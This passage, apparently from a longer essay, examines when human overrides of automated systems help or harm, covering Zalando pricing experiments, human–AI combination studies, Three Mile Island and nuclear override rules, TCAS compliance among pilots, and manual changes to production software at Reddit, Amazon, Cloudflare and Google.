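Most of the added profit came from a small part of the range. Kesavan and colleagues ranked 17,476 products by the previous year's gross margin (unit sales times profit per unit). The top tenth of products supplied about two thirds of the total gain, and the next tenth supplied most of the rest. Most of the merchants' adjustments to low-margin products added little profit or reduced it, and their adjustments in the third and fourth tenths from the bottom lowered profits. Perhaps the merchants took more care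 where more money was at stake.

Adjusting inputs produced a gain of 4.92% in one experiment, and overriding decisions produced a loss of 5.77% in the other. The experiments used different tools for different decisions, and neither tested both kinds of intervention side by side, so they don't establish that people should adjust inputs and never override decisions. The later experiment does show that regular human involvement can improve results even when an algorithm handles most of the task.

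### Zalando's filter

A company would like to know which overrides help and which do harm before it acts on them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested a way to tell them apart at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Zalando's algorithm forecasts weekly demand for each product in each country at 15 levels of discount, and picks the discount that should bring the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who each specialise in one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then cut the price further. Their interventions covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

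The managers follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they are at a disadvantage because they choose the same discount for a product in every country, while the algorithm sets a separate one for each. Some also distrust the algorithm, a reaction related to what psychologists call algorithm aversion.

Before each experiment, Huelden and colleagues scored the managers' interventions by comparing the profit margins that the company's software predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. The first experiment covered only the worst-scoring half of the interventions, and the second covered the whole range. In both, the company blocked the interventions for a random set of products and allowed them for the rest.

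| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 32,897 in 12 countries | About 650,000 in 8 countries |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| What the company blocked | Interventions with scores in the lower half | All interventions |
| Effect on price | +30% | +14% |
| Effect on units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Effect on revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Effect on profit | +237% | No clear change |

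The last column shows effects for products on which managers had intervened. These made up about 7% of the product and country combinations in the second experiment, but across the whole product range, blocking interventions had no measurable effect on revenue or profit.

The 237% is less impressive than it sounds because the starting point was low. When the interventions went through, one half of the products in the first experiment made a profit and the other half made a loss. Still, the managers were clearly selling a lot more clothes but making less money from them.

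In the second experiment, the average combined two opposite effects. Blocking the better-scoring half of interventions reduced profit. Blocking the worse-scoring half seemed to raise it, as in the first experiment, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure. A company would therefore do better to block only the low-scoring interventions than to block all or none of them.

It is odd that this filter works, because it uses the forecast to judge managers' decisions, and the case for letting managers intervene is that they know things the forecast doesn't include. Huelden and colleagues explain this by the limits that the company had placed on its algorithm. To guard against bad forecasts, the company did not let the algorithm change a price too much from one week to the next or go beyond a maximum discount. These limits sometimes stopped the algorithm from choosing a price that was better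 according to its own forecast. Managers could still choose that price, and when they did, it was usually a good one.

On this account, the managers helped partly by knowing when to relax a safety limit. But the filter will also block a manager with a true broken leg, who knows something that flatly contradicts the forecast, because the manager will get a bad score. In the first experiment, such cases were too few or too small to outweigh the bad interventions.

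Both experiments were also short. Managers often cut prices because they expect to be left with unsold stock, and the cost of that stock might appear only at the end of the season. A two-week trial could make such a price cut look worse than it was.

### People and AI across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people and an AI each did alone and how well they did together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did relatively well at creating content and worse at making decisions.

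That comparison is demanding, because a person can do better with an AI than without it and still count as a failure if the AI alone would have done better. But it is the right comparison for an override, because the alternative to overriding an automated system is to let it run. In many of the experiments, people received an AI's advice and then made the decision themselves, which is closer to the judges' situation than to Zalando's.

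Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems in them were far weaker than those of 2026. Stronger AI outperforms people on more tasks, and those are the kind of tasks where adding a person tended to make the results worse. People's private information may stay useful for longer, because a better model still lacks information such as what a supplier told a buyer in casual conversation.

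*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reads the same literature more hopefully. It argues that many experiments gave people little chance to learn when to rely on the AI, and that human–AI combinations do better when people get feedback. If so, the average result partly reflects how researchers set up their experiments.

Real operators often lack this feedback too, because of the selection problem. A judge who overrides a recommendation to release never finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court, and so can't learn from a needless detention. Angelova and colleagues propose regularly telling judges about released defendants who went on to misconduct, but this would teach them only about releases that went wrong. A retailer can give its managers better feedback by blocking a small random share of their overrides and showing each manager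 the results of both the blocked and the allowed ones. Managers can then see whether their own judgement improves the results. Zalando's experiments could have provided this kind of feedback, but its managers did not know about the first one while it was running.

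## Why reactor operators and pilots are told not to override safety systems

The nuclear and airline industries are stricter about overrides than shops or courts, partly because someone who has supervised an automated system for a long time is poorly prepared to take over suddenly. When a reactor is losing its cooling water or two airliners are about to collide, the person in charge has minutes or seconds to decide. Such emergencies are rare, and no two are alike. A retailer can test whether its buyers' overrides help by blocking some of them at random, but nobody can run that experiment during these emergencies.

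### Taking over late

Bainbridge (1983) explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, mostly with process plants such as chemical works in mind. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of their work as possible and leaves them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. These include dealing with failures, so the operator does only the hardest part of the job, and only rarely.

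Operators lose manual skill when they don't use it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few actions, and the output changes smoothly. A novice overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. A former expert who has spent months watching the automation may now control the plant like a novice. This loss of skill also makes faults harder to diagnose. If the pressure swings after the operator turns a valve, the plant may be faulty, or the operator may have turned the valve too far.

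Operators also lose track of what the process is doing. A person who runs a plant by hand remembers the latest readings, what they expect to happen next, and what they have already decided to do about it. This knowledge takes time to build up, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds doesn't have that time.

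Watching the screens more carefully helps little. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Some plants made operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault until the fault is too large to control, as the catalyst rule could at the polymer plant.

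Handing over control for even a single manoeuvre can affect what pilots remember. *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) describes a flight simulator experiment in which the autopilot could carry out an emergency manoeuvre for the crew. Once the danger had passed, pilots seemed to have trouble remembering which autopilot modes had been on before the manoeuvre and which speeds or altitudes air traffic control had given them.

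Bainbridge's advice depended on how fast a process can go wrong. If the process is simple and cheap to shut down, the automation should do so. If it can safely be left for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening. If it can fail within seconds, as a pressurised water reactor can, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

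She was also sceptical of relying on written instructions. Procedures can't cover every possibility, so operators have to fill the gaps. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

### Three Mile Island

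The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 is the standard example of operators turning off a safety system that was working correctly.

In a pressurised water reactor, pumps drive water through the hot core and then through steam generators. There it heats a separate supply of water, called feedwater, to make steam for the turbine. High pressure keeps the water in the reactor circuit from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it, controls this pressure. The core keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it still needs water around it.

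*Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued eight days after the accident, includes a preliminary chronology. It lists the early events as follows, with pressures in pounds per square inch (psi).

| Time from start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 (about 4 a.m.) | The feedwater supply fails and the turbine stops |
| 3–6 seconds | A relief valve on the pressurizer opens to let off pressure |
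| 9–12 seconds | The reactor shuts down automatically |
| 12–15 seconds | The pressure has fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it sticks open |
| 30 seconds | Backup feedwater pumps are running, but closed valves block the flow |
| 1 minute | The water level shown for the pressurizer starts to rise |
| 2 minutes | Emergency cooling starts automatically at 1,600 psi |
| 4 minutes 30 seconds | Operators turn off one emergency cooling pump |
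| 6 minutes | Water in the reactor circuit starts to boil, at about 1,350 psi |
| 10 minutes 30 seconds | Operators turn off a second pump |

The operators turned off the pumps because of the pressurizer's level gauge, which was off the top of its scale for most of this time. They took this to mean that the whole circuit was full, which would normally have been a fair inference. But the relief valve was stuck open, so water surged up into the pressurizer from the rest of the circuit. As the pressure fell, steam formed elsewhere in the circuit and pushed in more water, so the level in the pressurizer rose while the reactor was losing water.

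The operators' training made the mistake more likely because it had taught them not to let the pressurizer fill completely. A full pressurizer has no steam cushion, so operators can no longer control the pressure properly. The tank appeared too full and the pumps were adding more water, so turning off the pumps was a sensible response to the problem the operators thought they had.

The operators may have felt that they knew something the automation didn't, like the person who knows about the professor's broken leg. But the emergency cooling had started because the pressure was low, and in this accident the pressure was a better guide than the water level. The operators could see both readings. A high level with low and falling pressure suggested a leak at the top of the pressurizer, but they had to work this out within minutes while several other things were going wrong.

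Over the next two hours, operators switched the emergency cooling on and off, apparently still guided by the level gauge, and the reactor lost more water. They also turned off the main circulation pumps to protect them from damage because they were vibrating. Steam in the pipes then stopped the water from circulating by itself. The core began to heat up between 1 hour 45 minutes and 2 hours after the start, and fuel damage followed.

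Other manual actions helped. Eight minutes into the accident, someone opened the closed valves in the backup feedwater system, and after about 2.3 hours an operator shut off the leaking relief valve. The override was not the only cause, since the NRC attributed the accident to human, design and mechanical failures. But the emergency cooling had started as intended, and the operators stopped it while the reactor still needed it.

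### The 1979 instruction

NRC's *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979), issued on 21 April, told plants with reactors of the same make to ensure that operators did not override the automatic actions of safety systems unless leaving those systems running would make the plant unsafe. NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) had given the same instruction to plants with Westinghouse reactors a week earlier.

That instruction alone might not have saved Three Mile Island, because the operators there could have argued that filling the pressurizer was unsafe. The NRC therefore also specified when they could stop the high-pressure emergency cooling. If it has started automatically because of low pressure, it has to keep running until one of two conditions holds:

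- Both pumps of the separate low-pressure cooling system are delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute each, and the situation has been stable for 20 minutes.
- The high-pressure cooling has run for 20 minutes, and the water in all the main pipes to and from the reactor is at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure.

Operators who stop the cooling under the second condition have to restart it if they can't keep the 50-degree margin. This margin, called subcooling, shows how close the water is to boiling. Under this rule, the operators at Three Mile Island would not have been allowed to turn off either pump. They stopped the first after emergency cooling had been running for about two and a half minutes, and the second after eight and a half, when the water had already started to boil.

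Neither condition includes the level in the pressurizer. The NRC also wanted plants to tell operators not to rely on the pressurizer level gauge alone, and in the bulletin for Westinghouse reactors, it applied this to any single reading when others were available to confirm it.

Operators can follow such a rule only if they can see how close the coolant is to boiling. In April 1979, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended that control rooms always display this information. Operators could work it out from the pressure, the temperature and steam tables, but that is hard to do five minutes into an accident.

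The NRC soon had to amend the rule. The 5 April version set a minimum of 20 minutes and 50 degrees but no maximum. The 21 April version added that the reactor vessel's temperature and pressure limits should restrict how long the cooling ran and how far it went beyond 50 degrees. Pumping cold water into a hot steel vessel at high pressure can damage it, so a safety system that runs for too long can itself be dangerous.

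### The 30-minute rule

The NRC's instruction still relied on operators to obey it under pressure. Nuclear regulators in Europe also expect designers to build plants that don't need the operator's help early in an accident. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets out three main expectations:

- Safety systems should start automatically for any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes.
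- No human action should be necessary for about 30 minutes after that.
- Operators should be unable to cancel a correct action by a safety system, but able to start one themselves.

The guide quotes similar international texts. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) says that operators should not need to start safety systems within 30 minutes of the event that begins the accident. If a design requires them to act sooner, the plant has to justify this and have staff practise the procedure regularly in a full simulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives 30 minutes as an example of the minimum time to allow before relying on an action in the control room, and 60 minutes for an action elsewhere on the site. It also wants designers to assess how operators might make an accident worse by misdiagnosing it.

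WENRA's half hour starts with the event, whereas ONR's starts when the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed. The difference is often small. But if a fault goes undetected for ten minutes, operators at a plant that follows ONR's guide still get the full half hour.

The period limits what a safety case, which is the plant's formal argument that it is safe, can assume about its staff. Let D be the time operators need to notice and diagnose a fault and plan a response, and E the time they need to carry it out, both in minutes. The safety case can assume that they will finish no earlier than

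max(30, D) + E

and this has to be before the plant runs out of time. Suppose operators need 12 minutes to diagnose a fault and 5 to start a pump. They could probably have it running after 17 minutes, but the safety case has to assume 35. If the reactor needs the pump after 25 minutes, the pump has to start automatically. If the diagnosis takes 40 minutes, the safety case has to assume 45.

ONR chose a fixed period of 30 minutes because it believes people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident starts, when they are under stress and facing many alarms without yet understanding the situation. ONR says the figure does not come from measurements of how long operators take. That time depends on the fault, the plant and the training.

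During the half hour, the rule still lets operators start a safety system before it starts automatically and, if one fails, try to restore it or bring the plant to a safe state by other means. But they should be unable to turn off or turn down a safety system that is working correctly while a protection signal still calls for it.

A plant built this way would probably have kept the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island running for the first half hour. The cooling had started at 1,600 psi, and the pressure was only about 1,015 psi between 20 minutes and an hour into the accident. The operators might still have turned the cooling off later, and the core did not start to heat up until well after the first hour. But by then they would have had more water in the reactor and more time to find the leak.

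ONR allows several exceptions. Licensees of existing plants that don't meet the rule can argue their case individually, but they have to show why automating the action is not reasonably practicable. Licensees of simpler nuclear facilities can argue that they don't need the full period. The rule doesn't apply to severe accidents beyond what the plant's safety systems were designed to handle, although ONR still advises considerable caution about relying on quick human action in them. ONR also gives the example of a crane driver, who is already in control of the load and can deal with any fault by stopping. The driver might not need 30 minutes, because there is almost nothing to diagnose.

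The ban on cancelling safety actions applies only when those actions are correct. Someone may need to stop a safety system that acts on a false signal, and faulty automation has itself caused accidents.

### Collision avoidance in the air

An airliner's crew has much less than 30 minutes to avoid a collision. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft by radio. TCAS first alerts the pilots if another aircraft gets too close. If the danger grows, it issues a command, called a resolution advisory, to climb, descend, or level off. In the standard model, the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and then changes the aircraft's vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. A normal climb or descend command calls for 1,500 feet per minute, which an aircraft in level flight would reach about eight seconds after the command.

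On most aircraft TCAS, the collision avoidance system, cannot move the controls, so pilots override it by not following its commands. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their commands so that one crew climbs while the other descends. This makes overriding more dangerous than if only one aircraft were moving. If both crews follow their commands at 1,500 feet per minute, they add 1,000 feet of vertical separation in 20 seconds. If one crew does nothing, they add 500 feet, and if one crew does the opposite of its command, they add none because both aircraft move the same way.

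On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later, the jet's onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) told them to climb, and the Boeing's TCAS told its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, who did not know about the TCAS commands, and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

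When the collision happened, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, was already preparing a bulletin urging all crews to follow TCAS commands. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002) described several recent incidents, the first of which involved a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS.

According to guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, a TCAS command takes priority over a controller's instruction, and crews must tell the controller at once if following the command means departing from that instruction. In the United States, crews may decline to follow a command if they believe it would endanger the flight, or if they can definitely see the aircraft that caused it and stay safely clear. But FlightGlobal reports that IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, tells pilots not to assume that an aircraft they can see is the one TCAS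 has detected, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to a command.

Engineers also worked on TCAS itself. It can reverse its commands during an encounter, but European investigators found weaknesses in how it did so when one aircraft was not following its command. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes its evaluation of a 2004 proposal to change this logic. Better reversal logic gives a crew that is following TCAS some protection when the other crew is not.

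### How often pilots follow the commands

Eurocontrol checked how often pilots follow TCAS commands, using a year of radar recordings that covered more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. An early account, *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), reported that crews followed only 38% of commands. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* gives a figure of 58.7% from a later edition of the same study. The later figure is higher because the researchers added a second way of measuring pilots' responses, not because pilots had improved.

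The revised edition of *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) gives results for two methods of assessing compliance. It covers 1,176 first commands that lasted at least eight seconds, though not all of them could be assessed. Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the vertical speed the command requires. Method B checks whether it has reached the vertical speed possible in the time, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react and then a normal rate of acceleration.

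| Response | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | Not separate | Not separate | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The example of an aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet per minute shows why the methods differ so much. TCAS tells the crew to level off. A pilot who responds exactly as the standard model expects starts to slow the climb after five seconds, and eight seconds after the command the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. Method A may count this as an opposite response, whereas Method B counts it as following the command. Level-off commands made up 65% of the total, and the aircraft that received them were often climbing or descending fast. Michalski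 and Drozdowski suspect that Method A counts too many opposite responses.

The best overall estimate is therefore about 55%, and the finding that a third of crews flew the wrong way probably resulted mostly from how the researchers measured it. The revised edition has no overall figure of 58.7%. Its closest figure is 59%, for airline flights alone under Method B, so Airbus was probably using a figure for airlines.

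Compliance was worse for commands to climb or descend. Crews correctly followed no more than about a third of them, by either method and however long the researchers waited. Crews did better when they were already moving in the right direction. Of 22 crews in level flight told to climb, 2 followed the command correctly under Method B and 15 showed no response. Among the few close encounters in the data, the four aircraft that followed a descend command passed an average of 407 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 60 feet for the two that went the opposite way. With so few cases, the exact distances mean little.

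The study did not cover why crews failed to comply, but for many level-off commands, pilots have information that TCAS lacks. TCAS projects an aircraft's current path and doesn't account for the crew's plan to stop climbing at the altitude assigned by air traffic control. It may therefore issue a command because of an aircraft 1,000 feet above that altitude that was never in danger. A pilot who knows this may keep climbing and level off at the assigned altitude. This usually does no harm, but it relies on the other aircraft being where the pilot thinks it is.

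Pilots also get little practice. Drozdowski and Michalski found about one command per 6,567 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one roughly every nine years.

### Letting the autopilot respond

Airbus has connected TCAS to the autopilot so that the aircraft can follow a command by itself. If TCAS issues a command while the autopilot is on, the autopilot flies at a vertical speed slightly beyond the minimum required. Once the danger has passed, it returns towards the altitude the crew had selected. Pilots who prefer to fly the manoeuvre by hand can follow guidance on their displays, and they can return to the older procedure at any time. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by its A350s and A380s and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of cases where TCAS issued a command.

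SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, produced in 2011 for a European air traffic research programme, simulated what would happen if every type of aircraft with TCAS could follow its commands automatically. The simulations assumed that 20% of pilots without the automatic response would ignore the commands. Automatic responses clearly improved safety if the autopilot started the manoeuvre within four seconds, mainly because more aircraft followed their commands. With delays of five or seven seconds, many of the measures got worse.

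A fast response also lets TCAS wait longer before issuing a command. When SESAR's researchers delayed the commands by three seconds and had the autopilot respond within two, fewer aircraft received a command. The delay eliminated some needless level-off commands because TCAS had more time to detect that the aircraft was levelling off anyway. Airbus addresses the same problem with a function that slows the aircraft's climb or descent near its assigned altitude when TCAS first alerts the crew to nearby traffic.

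Experiments with pilots gave more mixed results. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots in a simulator complied fully in 68% of runs. Training and the automatic response both improved compliance, but the automatic response made it much worse for commands to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Such a command can look wrong to a pilot because it first takes the aircraft towards the danger.

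Pilots may have been switching the automation off in those cases. In the earlier experiment that Pritchett describes, they let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre in 83% of runs. They mostly disconnected it when the TCAS guidance was confusing and air traffic control was telling them to do something else. The Russian crew over Überlingen faced a similar conflict. Automation can prevent slow and clumsy responses, but pilots can still override a command they doubt, and some of the situations that cause the most doubt are also the most dangerous.

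In *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)*, IFALPA asks that pilots remain able to fly the commands by hand. They need to keep that skill because the automatic function can fail and many aircraft don't have it. Airbus found the function activated on only slightly more than 30% of its A320-family and A330 aircraft in service. It wants crews trained in both the automatic and manual procedures, and cites a recommendation that they practise their response to TCAS at least once every three years.

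## Why hand-made changes to running software cause trouble

An engineer who changes a running web service by hand usually has more time to think than a pilot who overrides a collision warning, and the change often works. But while the pilot's override affects one encounter, which is over in a minute or so, the engineer's change stays in the service after the emergency, and the next engineer may not know it exists.

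### The written description and the loop that enforces it

A large service may run on thousands of machines, too many for anyone to set up one by one. Engineers instead write down what they want, such as which programs should run, how many copies of each, and with what settings. They often keep this description in version control, which records who changed what and when. A control program then uses a feedback loop, like a thermostat's, to keep the real system matching the description.

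In Kubernetes, a separate controller manages each aspect of the system. If the description specifies ten copies of a program and a server failure leaves only nine running, a controller detects the difference and starts another. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a busy system may never reach a stable state, but this is harmless as long as the controllers can still make useful changes.

Such a loop cannot distinguish an accident from a repair, so if an engineer deliberately starts an eleventh copy by hand, the controller removes one.

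### A fix that works and then disappears

Suppose a shop's checkout program runs as ten copies, each with a memory limit of 1 GB. At 3 a.m. a surge of orders pushes the copies over the limit, and they start to crash. The engineer on call logs in and raises the limit to 2 GB on all ten, which stops the crashes. But she doesn't change the description, where the limit is still 1 GB.

If the control program checks memory limits, it resets all ten copies to 1 GB on its next pass. The crashes return, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that memory was never the problem.

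If the automation doesn't check the running copies against the description, the fix disappears more slowly. Routine upgrades and hardware faults might replace one copy a week, and each new copy is built from the description, without the fix. After a month, up to four of the ten copies could crash in the next surge while the others keep running, and whoever investigates will expect all ten to be identical. Engineers call this growing gap between the description and the real system "configuration drift".

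Argo CD, a tool that updates Kubernetes from a description in version control, lets teams choose which of these problems to have. According to its *Automated Sync Policy*, Argo CD does not by default undo a change made directly to the live system, but users can turn on "self-healing", which does. Self-healing soon removes the 3 a.m. fix, while leaving it off lets the live system stop matching its description. In either case, the fix lasts only if the engineer also changes the description.

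A control program can restart software that operators have stopped by hand. In August 2016, Reddit's engineers were moving the system that kept the list of working servers, as one of them explained in a talk published by InfoQ, a software news site. Another program, the autoscaler, used this list to replace dead servers, so the engineers stopped it by hand before they began. About a third of the way through the move, Puppet, a control program that ran every half hour, started the autoscaler again. The autoscaler was still reading the old list, so it treated the servers that had already moved as dead and shut down about a third of the total.

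This took 16 seconds, according to BYU-SE's *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, a university summary of Reddit's report. The site was down for an hour and a half and slow for another hour and a half. Stopping the autoscaler was the right decision, but the engineers had stopped only the running program. The speaker suggested also putting an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script, so that it would have quit as soon as Puppet restarted it.

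Drift can also mislead automation written later. Google's history of its own automation describes a storage cluster that engineers had set up not to use the first disk in each machine, so that it would respond faster. A year later, a program treated machines with an unused first disk as empty and wiped them all, though Google had other copies of the data.

### What else goes wrong with typed commands

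A command typed into a live system takes effect at once on every machine it targets. Often nobody else has read it, and it may leave no record, so the next engineer can't repeat it exactly or find out what changed. It may also treat only the symptom. If a checkout program has a fault that makes it use more and more memory, raising its memory limit to 2 GB only delays the crash, and the next person on call has to deal with both the original fault and an undocumented setting.

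Operators can mistype a command even when they follow a procedure. On 28 February 2017, an Amazon engineer investigating a slow billing system at S3, the company's file-storage service, ran a command to remove a few servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), the engineer was authorised and was using an established playbook, but entered one input incorrectly and removed far more servers than intended. Amazon had to completely restart two systems that S3 depends on, which it had not done in its larger regions for years, and S3 took more than four hours to return to normal. Amazon then changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and cannot take any system below its minimum capacity.

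### A missing parameter at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had an outage on 21 March 2025 because two commands were both missing the same parameter. Jones (2025) gives the company's account in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*. As a regular security precaution, engineers were replacing the credentials that the front end of R2, Cloudflare's file-storage service, used to reach the stored data. The procedure was to create new credentials, install them in the front end, and delete the old ones.

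At 20:19 UTC the engineers typed the two installation commands but left out the parameter that names the environment. The commands therefore used the default environment and sent the new credentials to a development copy of the front end. At 20:37 the engineers deleted the old credentials, which the live front end was still using. The deletion took time to spread through the storage system, so the first failures appeared at 21:38.

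The failures increased gradually, and the engineers suspected that the new credentials were not spreading properly. They created another set at 22:15 and installed it at 22:30, with the same parameter missing. They found the mistake at 22:36 by checking the live front end's release history, and the service recovered at 22:45. For 67 minutes, all file writes and about 35% of file reads had failed.

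Jones attributes the outage to human error, but the tools made the error easy to commit and hard to notice. They accepted a command that didn't specify an environment and silently picked one. The engineers also couldn't directly see which credentials the live front end was using.

Cloudflare now requires its staff to replace credentials through a release tool that enforces the choice of environment. Before deleting the old set, engineers have to check the front end's logs, which show the credentials in use. The company also wrote down its previously unwritten rule that at least two people should check the process. The rule may help less than the tool, because a reviewer can easily overlook a missing parameter.

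Six weeks earlier, someone dealing with a complaint about a phishing site had accidentally disabled the same front end, which took R2 down for 59 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) blamed human error and insufficient validation safeguards for that outage too.

### Zero Touch Prod

Google limits typed commands through a general rule for changes to production, the live systems that users depend on. According to *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), every change must be made by automation, checked by software beforehand, or made through an audited break-glass mechanism for emergencies.

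Much of the checking happens in what Google calls a safe proxy, a program between the engineer and the service. An engineer who wants to restart some servers sends the request to the proxy, which checks that she has permission, limits how many servers can restart at once, and records who asked for what, when and why. Risky commands also need a colleague's approval. Other checks can block the shutdown of a service that still has users, or freeze all changes during an outage.

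Czapiński and Wolafka use some simple arithmetic to explain why a large company needs this. If each of n engineers has a probability q of causing a major outage by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one outage is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a damaging mistake and each service has 14 engineers, the chance of at least one such mistake is just under 1.4% for one service and about 75% across 100 services with 1,400 engineers. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the 75% is the chance of a mistake somewhere in the company. The risk to each service is still 1.4%, as long as only its own team can damage it. The argument is stronger for shared systems, where one mistake can take down many services.

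They also tried to estimate the rule's value. They set criteria for classifying outages, applied them to a sample of postmortems (reports engineers write after an outage), and extrapolated to the rest. They concluded that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of all outages in scope, and that the savings were well above the cost of adopting it.

The 13% figure is a judgement made in hindsight by people who were promoting the rule, and their slides give neither the criteria nor the sample size. It is also unclear which outages the percentage covers, since Google elsewhere applies it to all the outages it evaluated. The figure makes no distinction between outages the rule would have prevented and those it would only have shortened. Still, the claim is modest, since it implies that about seven in eight of these outages would have happened much as they did.

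Few teams can automate everything. In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, Beekley and Bird (2022) describe how their team of site reliability engineers, who keep Google's services running, makes changes. The team uses full automation if it can. Otherwise, it prefers a tool that guides a person through the change, then a single typed command that a colleague has approved, and, as a last resort, emergency "break-glass" access. In the first year of enforcing this order, the team halved its use of approved typed commands.

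The same team still replaces a few unusual credentials by typing commands, with a colleague's approval, because automating the job would save only a couple of hours a year. Cloudflare's outage suggests that automating a rare task may be worthwhile, even if it saves little time, when one mistake can stop the service for an hour.

### Break-glass access

Break-glass access, named after fire alarms behind glass, is emergency permission to bypass the normal automated route. Engineers' actions are logged and reviewed afterwards. Google needs it because the proxies and approval system can also fail, perhaps in the same outage engineers are trying to fix, and without a bypass nobody could get in to repair them.

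Beekley and Bird's team allows it only if all of these conditions hold:

- An incident needs an immediate change to production.
- The tools can't make the change, or are not working.
- The system for getting a colleague's approval is not working either.
- The engineer is someone who should have access to the system in question.

An engineer can check each of these at the time, so they are a better test than "in an emergency". Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, add that few people should have this access, that staff should monitor every use, and that for some systems it should work only from particular rooms with extra locks. They suggest that each team review the past week's uses at its regular meeting. If engineers keep using this access for the same task, the normal tools probably lack a command for it.

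Operators need to practice using the bypass, and the bypass itself needs regular testing. The plant operators Bainbridge described lost skills they seldom used, and an emergency tool nobody has run for a year may have stopped working without anyone noticing. Beekley and Bird's team therefore uses the procedure regularly when there is no emergency.

AWS's guidance for cloud customers, *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation*, lists manual emergency workflows that skip steps in the automation among common bad practices. People are tempted to use an emergency route when they are only in a hurry, so Czapiński and Wolafka suggest counting how often staff use emergency procedures outside emergencies.

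### Google's checks on network changes

Management operations, such as upgrades, repairs and new settings, have caused at least 58% of outages since 2018 in the networks that connect the servers in Google's data centres. In *CAPA*, Liu, Scott and colleagues describe a "containment and prevention architecture" that Google built to limit the damage. People and programs must send requests to change the network through a small set of checking programs, and only these programs can make the changes.

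With a few exceptions, the checking programs allow a change only to equipment that is no longer carrying traffic. Most parts of the network have four independent sections, of which any three can carry the load. If one is out of service, whether for an upgrade or because it has broken down, a request to work on another has to wait. Further limits across all the data centres prevent a faulty change from reaching many of them at once.

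Liu and colleagues then reviewed the outages between 2018 and 2022 that had started with a management operation. For each one, they asked which of CAPA's mechanisms had helped, or would have helped if it had been in place. At least one mechanism applied in 84% of the outages. Rate limits, monitoring and automatic stops applied in 74%, and protecting spare capacity in 47%.

The 84% covers only outages that began with an operation, so it can't be compared directly with Zero Touch Prod's 13%. If 58% of all network outages began that way, CAPA could have prevented or mitigated roughly half of the total.

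The number of incidents also fell. The table shows incidents that began with an operation, adjusted for network size and scaled so that 2018 equals 1.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | 1.00 | 2.36 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Total duration | 1.00 | 5.96 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

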